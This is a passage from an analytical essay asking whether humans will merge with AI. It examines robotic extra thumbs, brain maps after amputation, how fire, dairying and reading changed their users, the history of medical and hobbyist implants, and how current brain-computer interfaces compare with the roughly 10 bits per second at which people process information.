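Most people who hope to merge with AI are not missing a body part, so an extra limb is a closer comparison than a replacement. The Third Thumb, designed by Dani Clode, is a robotic thumb that straps on beside the little finger. The wearer moves it by pressing down with the big toes. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation* (2021), Kieliba, Clode and colleagues trained 20 people to use it for about three hours a day over five days, while 11 others wore a thumb that did not move. The users learned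 to build a wooden-block tower one-handed while doing sums, and to touch the Thumb to their fingertips blindfolded. They also reported feeling more strongly than before that the Thumb was part of their body and under their control.

Kieliba and colleagues scanned the volunteers' brains before and after the training as they moved their own fingers. After five days, the activity patterns for the different fingers of the right hand had become less distinct, while those for the left hand had not. However, the change in the users was not significantly larger than the change in the people with the motionless thumb. Twelve users returned for another scan 7 to 10 days after the training, and by then the change seemed to have at least partly reversed, although these scans did not differ significantly from those taken straight after training.

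The experiment found a change in how the brain represents the hand, but it could not establish whether the brain had begun to represent the Thumb as a sixth digit, because the Thumb could not go in the scanner. Kieliba and colleagues compare learning to use the Thumb to learning the piano. They argue that an ordinary tool suits the grips a hand already has, whereas the Thumb requires people to coordinate their fingers in new ways. Trained pianists also have less distinct finger representations than novices, but researchers do not conclude from this that pianists' brains treat the piano as part of the body. Kieliba and colleagues do not know whether the change in hand representation helps people use the Thumb, interferes with their control of the hand or does neither.

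The brain can start to adapt to an extra finger much sooner than this. In *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb*, researchers stimulated the motor cortex magnetically while people wearing a different robotic finger imagined grasping things. The pattern of signals to the hand and forearm muscles had changed after a few minutes of training.

### A map that survives amputation

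*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) reported that the brain's map of the body stayed stable in three adults who lost an arm. It followed them from before the amputation until between six months and five years afterwards, and compared them with 16 two-handed people. Neuroscientists had long believed that the adult brain redraws this map after an amputation, with the area for the face taking over the area for the missing hand. If the brain gave up limbs that easily, it might also take on new ones easily. Most of the human evidence for this redrawing came from comparing amputees with other people.

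All three could still feel and move a phantom hand. When they moved its fingers in the scanner, their brain activity closely matched the activity their real fingers had produced. A computer program trained to tell the fingers apart using scans from before the operation could still do so significantly better than chance on each person's last scan. The brain area for the lips had not spread into the area for the hand. The maps of 26 people who had lost an arm on average more than 23 years earlier looked similar. Three people is a small sample, but each was compared with their own scans from before the operation, which avoids the main problem with the older studies.

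This makes the Third Thumb result more surprising. Kieliba told Inverse that a change after five days was "not trivial to us", given how stable the hand's representation is even after amputation. Both findings could hold if the map depends on the commands the brain sends out, since people with a phantom hand go on sending the old commands, whereas people with an extra thumb have to learn new ones. Schone and colleagues also studied the primary sensorimotor areas, not the parietal region where Iriki recorded, so a stable map of the body could exist alongside a more flexible estimate of what is within reach.

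The stable map is useful for BCIs because the brain still has a detailed representation of the missing hand years later, which a BCI could use to control a robotic arm. The robotic arm would then take the missing arm's place in the brain. Sending signals from the device back to the brain also seems to help. *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment* describes amputees who came to feel that they themselves were controlling a robotic hand when a two-way interface let them feel it move.

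Unlike these devices, an AI would act partly on its own. A rake or a rod does only what its user makes it do, and much of the feeling that a device belongs to the body seems to come from controlling it. Researchers have begun to study limbs that partly move on their own. *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment* (2026) tested one in virtual reality and found that its speed affected how strongly people felt it was part of them.

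### How far bodily incorporation weakens P1

The grabber experiments would be strong evidence against P1 if it meant that tools leave the brain's model of the body unchanged. Using a cheap tool for a few minutes can change how people move their own arm and where they feel its parts to be. Even if this is a skill, the brain may learn it by adjusting its model of the arm. But the evidence falls well short of showing that the brain generally treats tools as limbs. It is strongest for simple handheld objects, while for artificial hands, where one would most expect the idea to hold, the evidence goes against it. None of these experiments tested people driving or typing.

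Alexander was talking about implants and single minds, so he could accept all of this, and some of it supports his explanation of why nobody asks for a gun in the arm. The monkeys' neurons stopped responding to the far space once the rake was out of use. The longer-arm effect in people is known to last only 10 to 15 minutes, which is as long as Cardinali and colleagues kept measuring. His explanation fits a brain that can start treating a tool as part of the body within minutes and later stop. It would be weaker for a device that worked only by exchanging signals with the brain, because nobody can pick that up and put it down.

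## What the history of tools and implants shows

Some technologies have much longer-lasting effects than a rake or a grabber. Fire, dairying and writing changed human bodies or brains without being implanted, and they are better evidence than cars or spectacles that humans have already merged with their tools.

### Tools that changed their users

Every known human population cooks. Wrangham and Carmody (2010), in *Human adaptation to the control of fire*, argue that people need to cook. Much raw starch and protein passes through the small intestine undigested, and microbes in the large intestine then use up some or all of its energy. Cooking lets the body digest more of the food before it reaches those microbes. They estimate that cooking increases the energy people get from starchy foods by 12 to 35 per cent, and from egg protein by 45 to 78 per cent.

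Their most striking evidence comes from a survey of 513 long-term raw-foodists in Germany. About half of the women who ate only raw food had stopped menstruating, although they could use blenders and buy domesticated crops from around the world. The survey can't rule out other reasons why the women were short of energy, but the problem was more common the more raw food they ate and the longer they had been eating it.

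The human body also looks adapted to cooked food. Our intestines are about 60 per cent of the size expected for a primate of our mass, and our molars are small too. Wrangham and Carmody trace these changes to *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago with smaller teeth and probably a smaller gut than its ancestors. If they are right, a tool changed the anatomy of our species.

Critics doubt that people were cooking so early. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the date when the human brain began to grow does not match the evidence for controlled fire. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2025), in *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, argue that early humans first used fire to smoke meat and keep predators off it. A hippopotamus could feed 25 people for 22 days if they could keep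 the meat from rotting and stop lions from stealing it. They say that cooking would not have been worth the effort of keeping a fire going, although their own figures make this a close call for meat, with a gain of about 1,200 calories an hour against an expenditure in the high hundreds. Wrangham (2017), in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, concedes that evidence of fire is scarce before about 400,000 years ago and that no account of the timing is yet satisfactory. The oldest known site where people made fire, rather than just collecting it from wildfires, is also about 400,000 years old, according to the Natural History Museum's *Groundbreaking discovery shows humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier*.

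People can't live on raw wild food with a gut this small, so humans depend on fire today whichever side is right about *Homo erectus*. The critics may be right that something other than cooking shrank the gut.

The evidence from dairying is genetic. Most people lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, during childhood, but *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* estimates that about a third now keep it for life. Stock and Wells (2023) write in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* that several mutations produced this ability in different parts of the world after people began keeping herds. The European mutation became much more common within the last 4,000 years.

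Drinking milk was not enough to make these genes spread. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) mapped prehistoric milk use from about 7,000 traces of fat in pottery from more than 550 sites. The amount of milk people used did little to explain where the gene spread. Famine and disease explained it better, and the paper proposes that, among people who could not digest milk, it seriously harmed only those already starving or ill. Dairying is also widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common, according to Callaway's *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* (2022). Turning milk into cheese or yoghurt removes much of the lactose. A population can therefore build its diet around a technology without evolving a genetic adaptation to it.

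Reading became widespread only in the past few hundred years, as Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) point out in *The reading brain*. That is too recent for genes to have adapted to it, so each reader's brain has to change through learning. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The better people read, the more strongly strings of letters activated a patch of visual cortex on the left side of the brain, now known as the visual word form area. Reading skill accounted for nearly half of the variation in this response. Written sentences also activated the brain's network for spoken language in people who could read. Most of these changes appeared even in those who had learned as adults.

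Dehaene and colleagues also found that the same patch responded slightly less to faces in readers than in non-readers from similar backgrounds, as if writing had taken over some of the space. A later study of more than 90 adults in northern India found no such loss. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019) describes the word area as lying on top of its neighbours and still responding to other things. Comparisons of readers with non-readers are weakened by other differences between the groups. Some of the differences that Dehaene and colleagues saw in responses to faces and houses had more to do with living in a town than with reading. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, avoided this problem by following illiterate adults in India as they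 learned to read, and found that their brains changed too.

None of this involves implants. The hearth, the herd and the book stay outside the body, while people take in cooked food and milk through the mouth and written words through the eyes. Fire is an extreme case of reliance, and writing combines shared thinking with a lasting change in the brain. Alexander could accept both points without giving up P1.

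They are a bigger problem for his argument for it. He looks for people who would choose to have a tool put in their arm, and finds none. But nobody chose to need cooked food. People made everyday choices about what to eat, and their descendants came to need fire. If humans gradually merged with AI in this way, they might never have a chance to refuse. On the other hand, genes took thousands of years to respond to milk, every child still has to be taught to read, and the tools are still outside the body.

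### Devices that replace a lost function

On 8 October 1958, the surgeon Åke Senning implanted the first complete pacemaker at the Karolinska Hospital in Stockholm. *History of cardiac pacemaker therapy in Germany* describes the patient, Arne Larsson, whose failing heart rhythm caused 20 to 30 attacks a day. Despite misgivings, the pioneers went ahead because his desperate wife insisted. The device failed within a day, and a second lasted eight days. Larsson eventually used 22 pulse generators and died of cancer in 2001, aged 86. The manufacturer never applied for a patent because it thought few people would buy a pacemaker.

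Surgeons now implant about a million pacemakers a year, roughly 80 per cent of them in people over 65, according to *Cardiac pacing and lead devices management*. How many a country uses depends heavily on its health system. The European Society of Cardiology's *Pacemaker implantations (per million people)* lists about 1,148 per million people in Germany in 2023 and 34 per million in Azerbaijan in 2024, a gap far too large for differences in heart health to explain.

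Cochlear implants also took decades to become routine. Researchers in Paris stimulated the hearing nerve directly in 1957, and surgeons in Los Angeles implanted the first device in 1961, according to *A Five-Decade Text Mining Analysis of Cochlear Implant Research*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one in 1984, which *Cochlear implants in the United Kingdom* treats as the point when the implants went from an experiment to a clinical service. *Equitable access to cochlear implants* estimates that total recipients reached a million between 2021 and 2022. About 50 million people have hearing loss severe enough that they might benefit, though not all of them are candidates.

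In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain, and an implanted device sends pulses through them to control abnormal activity. The FDA approved the stimulators for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002. *Unlocking the future of deep brain stimulation* (Shaheen and Flouty, 2024) gives an estimate of more than 160,000 patients worldwide. That is probably too low by now, since Medtronic, one manufacturer, reports more than 200,000 since 1987 in *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association*. Shaheen and Flouty put the number treated for psychiatric conditions at fewer than 500, so even among people who are ill, surgeons have mostly used the stimulators for a few movement disorders.

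Surgeons first implanted a pacemaker in a person in 1958. Before then, anyone reasoning from precedent would have said that humans do not put machines in their hearts, and they would have been wrong within a few decades. The fact that people have never done something is therefore weak evidence that they never will once somebody invents a device that does something new, though the pacemaker does not show that healthy people will want implants.

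### Implants for people who are not ill

The most common electronic implant among healthy people is probably a chip the size of a grain of rice, placed under the skin of the hand and used to open doors or pay for snacks. More than 4,000 Swedes had one by October 2018, Northeast Indiana Public Radio (2018) reported. By the third year of the Covid pandemic, the number was about 6,000, according to Snopes' *Will an Implanted Microchip Replace Cards as Vaccine Passports?*. Sweden, the country best known for these implants, has around ten million people, so fewer than one in a thousand had one. In 2017, a vending machine company in Wisconsin attracted worldwide attention with a plan to chip just 50 employees. Fortune (2017) quoted an industry representative who thought people would first have to get over an "ick" factor.

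A few people have gone much further. In 2002, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had surgeons place an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in his left arm, where it recorded from the nerve and stimulated it. He used the array to move a robotic hand in England from New York, and to sense by ultrasound how far away objects were. Surgeons removed the array after about three months. Warwick was healthy and had a two-way connection to his nervous system, so he comes closer to what supporters of merger want than anyone with a chip in the hand. But he did it as an experiment, and hardly anyone has followed him.

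Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born seeing only in shades of grey, began with a camera and headphones that turned colours into sounds. In 2004 he had an antenna fixed to his skull to do the same through vibrations in the bone. It later let him detect infrared and ultraviolet light, which people can't see. The antenna began as a substitute for a missing ability and became an enhancement. He preferred the implant even though he also had a wearable version that worked.

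Implants generally spread when they restore something the body has lost, and stay rare when a healthy person could hold or wear a device that does the same job. Contraception is a large exception. Well over a hundred million women use a contraceptive coil or implant, though most are healthy and could use pills or condoms. Many choose it because they don't have to remember it. Plenty of healthy people also have breast implants. These are not tools in the sense that a sword or a laptop is, so they do not refute P1, but they do show that healthy people will put things inside their bodies when being inside is what makes those things useful.

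### Why healthy people rarely choose implants

Alexander's explanation is that implants offer no benefit over handheld tools. At least four other explanations are possible, and they lead to different forecasts.

Surgical risk clearly matters for brain implants. A meta-analysis of 15,842 deep brain stimulation procedures found infections in 5 per cent, according to *Neurostimulation device infection control in China and the United States*. Deaths are much rarer. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders in Spain* found that 0.27 per cent of patients died in hospital after implantation between 2002 and 2019, and only 0.05 per cent in the last six of those years. Even pacemakers cause short-term complications in up to 12 per cent of patients, *Leadless Pacemakers* reports. A healthy person has good reason to refuse such risks for a small convenience. But risk does little to explain why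 so few people have chips in their hands, since implanting one takes a single injection.

People may also not want to be stuck with old technology. Larsson accepted new pulse generators for four decades because he needed a working heart. Someone who replaces a phone every three years would be less willing to have an operation each time. Removing or revising a brain stimulator was also no safer than putting one in, and 0.6 per cent of the Spanish patients died in hospital after a removal or revision. Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the part that ages fastest outside the body. Cochlear implants already work this way, with a sound processor behind the ear that the user can replace without surgery.

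People may also want to be able to put a tool down. The World Economic Forum's *Employees at this Swedish company can get a microchip inserted* (2017) notes that a chip, like a swipe card, can record how often someone comes to work, but its owner cannot easily leave it at home. Patrick Mesterton, who ran the company, admitted that he had doubts before getting his chip. A gun implanted in the arm would be far worse, because its owner would have to carry it everywhere, even while asleep or at the bank. Contraceptive implants are different because the user wants the effect all the time.

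Law restricts brain implants more than implanted microchips. Companies need a regulator's approval to sell a brain stimulator, and so far regulators have approved them for treating illness. Wisconsin had banned compulsory microchips in 2006, but the vending company's employees volunteered, as did Sweden's users. Voluntary chips were legal in both places, but very few people wanted one.

The table sets out what to expect if each explanation were the main one.

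| Main reason implants are rare | If surgery becomes safe | If the benefit becomes large |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical risk | Many more healthy people get them | Some accept the risk, as patients do now |
| Obsolescence | They spread somewhat, because replacement is easier | People still wait if a much better model is coming |
| Inability to put the tool down | Little changes unless removal is also safe | They spread for things people want all the time |
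| Law | Little changes until regulators agree | People press for approval or travel abroad |
| No benefit over the hand | They stay rare | They spread |

Chips implanted in the hand are the best test because they are cheap, legal and fairly safe. Few people get them, which supports Alexander's explanation, though squeamishness and the wish to leave a tool at home may also contribute. For brain implants, the history doesn't show which explanation is right. No healthy person has yet been able to buy a safe, legal brain implant that does something very useful, so nobody knows how many would refuse one.

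If people have stayed separate from their tools because merging brought no benefit, they should be willing to merge when it does. This is a problem for the argument from precedent, because the better Alexander's explanation fits the past, the more his forecast depends on AI implants bringing no great benefit either. He cannot establish that from history alone, so he needs P2 and P3.

### Which past tools are a fair comparison for AI

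If P1 is read purely as an induction, each tool is a trial that could have ended in merger but did not. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after *n* trials with *s* successes, the chance of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Alexander names four tools and no mergers, which gives a 1/6 chance that the next tool ends in merger. A thousand tools with no mergers would give about one in a thousand.

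The rule assumes that the trials are alike in every way that matters. If the list of tools includes only devices that must touch the nervous system to work, and implantation counts as success, then cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators are two successes in two trials, which gives 3/4. Neither number is a serious forecast, because the result depends almost entirely on which tools are listed, and that choice requires a view of why people implant some tools and carry others.

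Swords and guns are a poor match for AI because they act on the world outside the body and would work no better if connected to the brain. Medical implants work in a more similar way, but their users are a worse match, because a person with Parkinson's disease is trying to regain an ability that others have and will put up with a lot to do it.

Phoenix compared brain chips with smartphones in a TED talk that the Center for Genetics and Society reported. Smartphones are probably the closest match among everyday tools, since people use them to think and communicate. But people who first resisted smartphones eventually accepted a device that stayed in their pockets. Smartphones show that people quickly take up a useful information tool and can use it all day without wanting it under the skin.

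AI agents also differ from all of these because they act partly on their own, so a herd of cattle may be a better comparison than a sword. Herders and cattle have lived together for about 10,000 years. Each has changed the other's biology, but they are still separate species. That favours Alexander's view that close dependence need not end in merger. However, humans, the more intelligent species, have controlled the cattle's breeding, so the example is not very reassuring about the terms on which humans and AI might live together.

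All these precedents come from a time when almost no device could exchange rich signals with the brain. Some brain stimulators can now record as well as stimulate. Medtronic (2025) says that more than 40,000 patients have a model that can do both, and describes the software that adjusts the stimulation automatically as the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever. This interface is literally two-way, but it works like a thermostat, detecting a signal related to the disease and turning the stimulation up or down. Even counting Warwick's array, nobody has offered healthy people a rich connection, so there is no record of them accepting or refusing one. Devices that record far more of the brain's activity are still in trials with patients.

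When two devices have done much the same job, nearly everyone has picked the one outside the body. An implant connected to an AI would therefore have to be much better than the same AI on a screen, which would be hard because reading is already so effective. Dehaene and colleagues scanned people's brains while giving them simple instructions to calculate or press a button. In good readers, written instructions activated the areas for calculation and hand movement as strongly as spoken ones did. A literate person already has a fast route, without surgery, from text to the parts of the brain that understand and act on it. This history offers hardly any guidance about emulated people, who would need no operation either way.

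## Whether a direct connection to the brain is something new

Supporters of merger can reply that this history is irrelevant because swords, cars and phones never exchanged signals with the brain. Alexander answers that a working BCI would be little better than a handheld calculator, and that a merger would be much harder to achieve (P2). Whether he is right depends on what BCIs can do.

### How a BCI reads from the brain

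Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode can pick up if it is close enough. Surgeons usually place the electrodes in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles, because paralysed people still produce these commands when they try to move, even though the commands never reach their muscles. A computer counts the spikes at each electrode many times a second, producing a stream of numbers that changes with what the person is trying to do.

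A program called a decoder then has to learn which numbers go with which attempts. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink trained one for Kenneth Shock, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the neurons controlling the muscles. Shock worked through sentences the engineers gave him, first aloud, then mouthing them silently, and finally without moving at all. The decoder learned to turn his brain signals into phonemes, the sounds that make up words. The computer now assembles these into words and speaks them in a copy of his old voice.

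Typing implants work in much the same way. BrainGate, a long-running academic trial, assigns each letter of a keyboard its own combination of finger and position (up, down or curled), according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. The participant attempts the movement, the decoder picks the most likely letter, and a language model corrects the text. So an AI already sits between the person's brain and the words on the screen, though it works much like a phone's autocorrect.

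To use these implants, a person has to try to say the words, or imagine moving a finger or a cursor, according to *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026). The implants don't pick up stray thoughts or memories.

### What implants could do by late 2026

Neuralink had 21 participants at the end of January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which collects the company's published figures up to 30 October. Most of the published results concern moving a cursor, and Neuralink reports them in bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* gives a standard formula for such tests:

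*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*S* − 2*E*) / *t*

Here *N* is the number of targets on the screen, *S* the number of selections, *E* the number of errors and *t* the time in seconds. On a grid of 33 targets, each selection is worth five bits. Someone who makes 60 selections in a minute, five of them wrong, scores about 4.2 bits per second.

In a 2017 Stanford study, three patients controlled a cursor at between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Several of Neuralink's participants have since reached 8 to 10, which the company says is the normal range for an able-bodied person using a mouse. One of them passed 10 in his first week. Another, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day.

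Speech decoding advanced quickly in 2023, when one group reached 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and another reached 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000, according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Both systems made frequent mistakes, and a BrainGate system the following year was slower but far more accurate. Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, used its 256 electrodes to speak at about 32 words per minute, and it got 97.5 per cent of his words right over more than eight months, according to Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024). By June 2026 he could talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication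 for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two other BrainGate participants who used a typing implant at home. The faster one typed 22 words per minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, and calibration took as few as 30 attempted sentences.

Neuralink's own speech trial, VOICE, aims for 140 words per minute. In March 2026 the system still needed a few seconds to decode what Shock was trying to say, and it made errors, according to Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !*. In late October, engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a VOICE participant. He telephoned his wife in his synthetic voice and gave orders to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer, according to CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). Grok received commands that an able-bodied person could have typed, which falls short of the union of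 brain and AI that Musk has been promising. The features are prototypes that Neuralink has tried with one person, and it has not published their speed or accuracy.

Other companies have made different compromises between safety and detail. Synchron threads its device through blood vessels to avoid opening the skull, but its users can do little more than make simple selections, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink*. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface. NEO, a device developed at Tsinghua University in China, rests its electrodes on the membrane around the brain and lets people with spinal injuries operate a robotic glove. Altman's Merge Labs, which raised about $250 million in January 2026, hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

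All the results from implants come from patients. Healthy people can wear devices outside the head, but these are much weaker. Brainfingers, a headband that picks up signals through the forehead, scored under 0.5 bits per second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, while a mouse scored about 5 to 6.

### Why writing to the brain is harder

A device writes to the brain by sending small currents through electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. The effect depends on where the electrodes are. Current in the area for touch can produce a sensation in the hand, and current in the visual cortex can make the person see a point of light.

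Cochlear implants are the main success of this approach. The inner ear arranges the hearing nerve by pitch, so a couple of dozen electrodes can each carry one band of sound. Work on touch is at an earlier stage, though *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) notes that brain stimulation has already helped people control a robotic arm. Vision has had the worst results. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind, and the main companies had gone out of business and left people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. A newer retinal chip, PRIMA, has since helped some people with macular degeneration read letters. Neuralink wants to bypass the eye and stimulate the visual cortex. Its *Clinical Trials* page still lists the human trial as upcoming and so far names one recipient,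 a blind cat called Kaya.

Reading from the brain is easier than writing to it, partly because a decoder only has to tell patterns of activity apart. If a few hundred neurons reliably fire differently for "b" and "p", it can distinguish the two even if nobody understands what those neurons do. Writing requires producing the right pattern, and one electrode excites many neurons at once, including neurons that would normally be doing different things. Training a system to write is also harder. Engineers can ask a person to attempt a known sentence a hundred times and record what happens, but to find out what a pulse of current feels like, they have to deliver it and ask.

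Restoring sight also requires far more information than typing. A typing implant has to recover one letter at a time, while the eye sends the brain up to about 100 megabits per second. An implant that produces a hundred points of light replaces a tiny part of that.

### How fast people and implants pass on information

In 2018, Musk said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow for communicating with an AI. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people do almost everything at about 10 bits per second, so they think the fingers are not the cause.

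Their main example is an expert typist working at 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this amounts to choosing among about 1,000 possible strings of letters each second.

To check whether slow hands limit how fast people perform, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. If hands were the limit, people should be far quicker at these tasks. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. One champion needed about 5.5 seconds to study a cube that has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second.

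The table puts people and implants on the same scale by counting five characters per word and one bit per character.

| Activity or device | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant (2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Harrell's speech implant (2024) | 32 | 2.7 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typing on a keyboard | 51 | 4.3 |
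| Speech implant, 125,000-word vocabulary (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, 1,024-word vocabulary (2023) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13.3 |

The accurate implants are about as fast as typing on a phone. The two from 2023 are nominally faster than an average typist, but their errors reduce that advantage, and words from a small vocabulary carry less information because they are easier to guess.

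Neuralink's cursor scores look much better than this because the test uses random targets. On a screen with 26 letters and a space, 10 bits per second means choosing about two characters per second, or roughly 25 words per minute. English text at that speed carries about 2 bits per second. A participant who controls the cursor as well as someone using a mouse therefore still writes much more slowly than a typist.

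Reading is faster than anything in the table. Zheng and Meister put it at 28 to 45 bits per second, so information already travels from an AI to a person several times faster than it comes back. A two-way interface would therefore have the most room to improve the speed from person to AI, but that speed may be limited by how quickly people decide what to say. On 30 October 2026, Musk predicted that within a few years Neuralink's users would communicate faster than the fastest human speech and typing. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, because they predict his brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second.

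Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, reported a rate of more than 200 bits per second in *Think Fast*. Its engineers played sequences of tones to sheep and identified the tones from activity in the animals' auditory cortex. This is good evidence that an implant can carry 200 bits per second. But the engineers chose the tones, so it doesn't show that a sheep, or a person, could make choices at that rate.

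Buterin argues for BCIs on the grounds that they would cut each exchange with a computer from seconds to milliseconds. This argument has the same problem. The Paradromics system has a delay of only 11 milliseconds at 100 bits per second, but at 10 bits per second a person processes only about a tenth of a bit in that time, and a single yes-or-no decision takes one bit.

### Objections to the ten-bit estimate

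The figure depends on which information is counted. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard a typist strikes the keys, because it doesn't change the text. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that they had also left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including these would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and conscious tasks matter most to someone who wants to think with an AI.

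Estimates vary even for conscious tasks. Zheng and Meister's own survey ranges from about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses to as much as 50 for recognising objects. It lists speech in 17 languages at 39, although the same paper gives 13 for English narration. The higher figure was calculated with less allowance for how predictable language is. If the true limit were 40, a perfect implant might make an expert typist four times faster. That would be well worth having, but far short of the leap Musk and Kurzweil have in mind.

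Jiang raises a more basic doubt. The brain may have a faster stream of plans and meanings that never reaches the muscles, which these studies would miss because everyone in them was using a body. Blindfold speedcubing is some evidence against this. So is the brain-imaging study *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, which found that the brain handles two tasks largely in parallel while sensing but chooses responses one at a time. Neither rules out a faster stream. A better implant could settle the matter, because a participant who kept up 100 bits per second of deliberate speech would refute Zheng and Meister.

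In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts the estimate but denies that it makes fast implants pointless. He writes for Paradromics, which is developing such an implant. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each throw expresses one bit. A blind and paralysed player could take part by hearing "It's a cat" and answering "Left", but would miss everything that makes the game fun. Angle also argues that an implant needs many electrodes to recover a few bits, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate that contains very little data.

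This is a good argument for restoring sight and movement. It is a weaker argument for merging with AI to keep up with it, because a richer experience would not help people decide faster. That experience would matter more to someone who wanted to share an AI's perceptions.

### The calculator in the head

These rates can be used to test Alexander's example on a harder problem than 7 + 5, such as 4,817 × 3,926. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits, so the eight digits in the question hold about 27 bits. The answer, 18,911,542, holds about as many. At 10 bits per second, a person needs nearly three seconds to specify the question and nearly three more to take in the answer, wherever the calculator is. An implant would save the time spent finding the calculator and prevent some typing mistakes. Alexander seems to be right about a calculator of this kind.

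But an implanted calculator could work differently. People who look at a ripe tomato see that it is red without asking what colour it is and waiting for a reply. Perhaps somebody with a good enough implant could look at a restaurant bill and know the total in the same way, which nobody can do with a handheld calculator. The implant would pick up the figures from the brain activity that reading the bill produces, and the total would come to mind without appearing as digits anywhere.

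Smart glasses could do part of it without surgery, by reading the bill with a camera and displaying the total. That would probably be good enough for a restaurant bill. The implant would have a clearer advantage during a long chain of reasoning, where stopping to read each result interrupts the thought.

The comparison with colour may be too encouraging. Engineers can already produce points of light by stimulating the visual cortex, and could in principle arrange them into digits, but the person would still have to read them. For someone to know a total without reading it, an implant would have to produce whatever pattern of brain activity amounts to knowing it, and nobody can yet identify that pattern, let alone produce it. Jiang argues that an implant could not install a skill such as piano playing all at once, because the skill depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and years of correcting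 mistakes. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts directly into the brain.

### What would differ in kind from a keyboard

A person using a keyboard decides what to say, sends it and reads the reply. The speech and typing implants keep these steps and replace only the fingers or the mouth. They can transform the life of someone who can't move or speak, but otherwise they differ from a keyboard only in speed, and most healthy people would find them slower.

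A few existing devices work without messages. Some people with Parkinson's disease have adaptive stimulators, which respond to brain signals the patient never chose to send and don't require the patient to read anything. These stimulators differ in kind from devices that rely on messages, but they have nothing to do with what the patient is thinking.

A merger with AI would need a device that works like the stimulators but deals with thoughts. Neuralink has taken a small step in this direction. VOICE participants used to need a physical button to start and stop the decoder, but a prototype now detects from brain activity when the person wants to speak. Jiang expects implants with more electrodes to pick up movements in preparation, shifts of attention, tiredness, emotions and the brain's response to its own errors. An AI could use these signals to detect a user's confusion before the user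 mentioned it.

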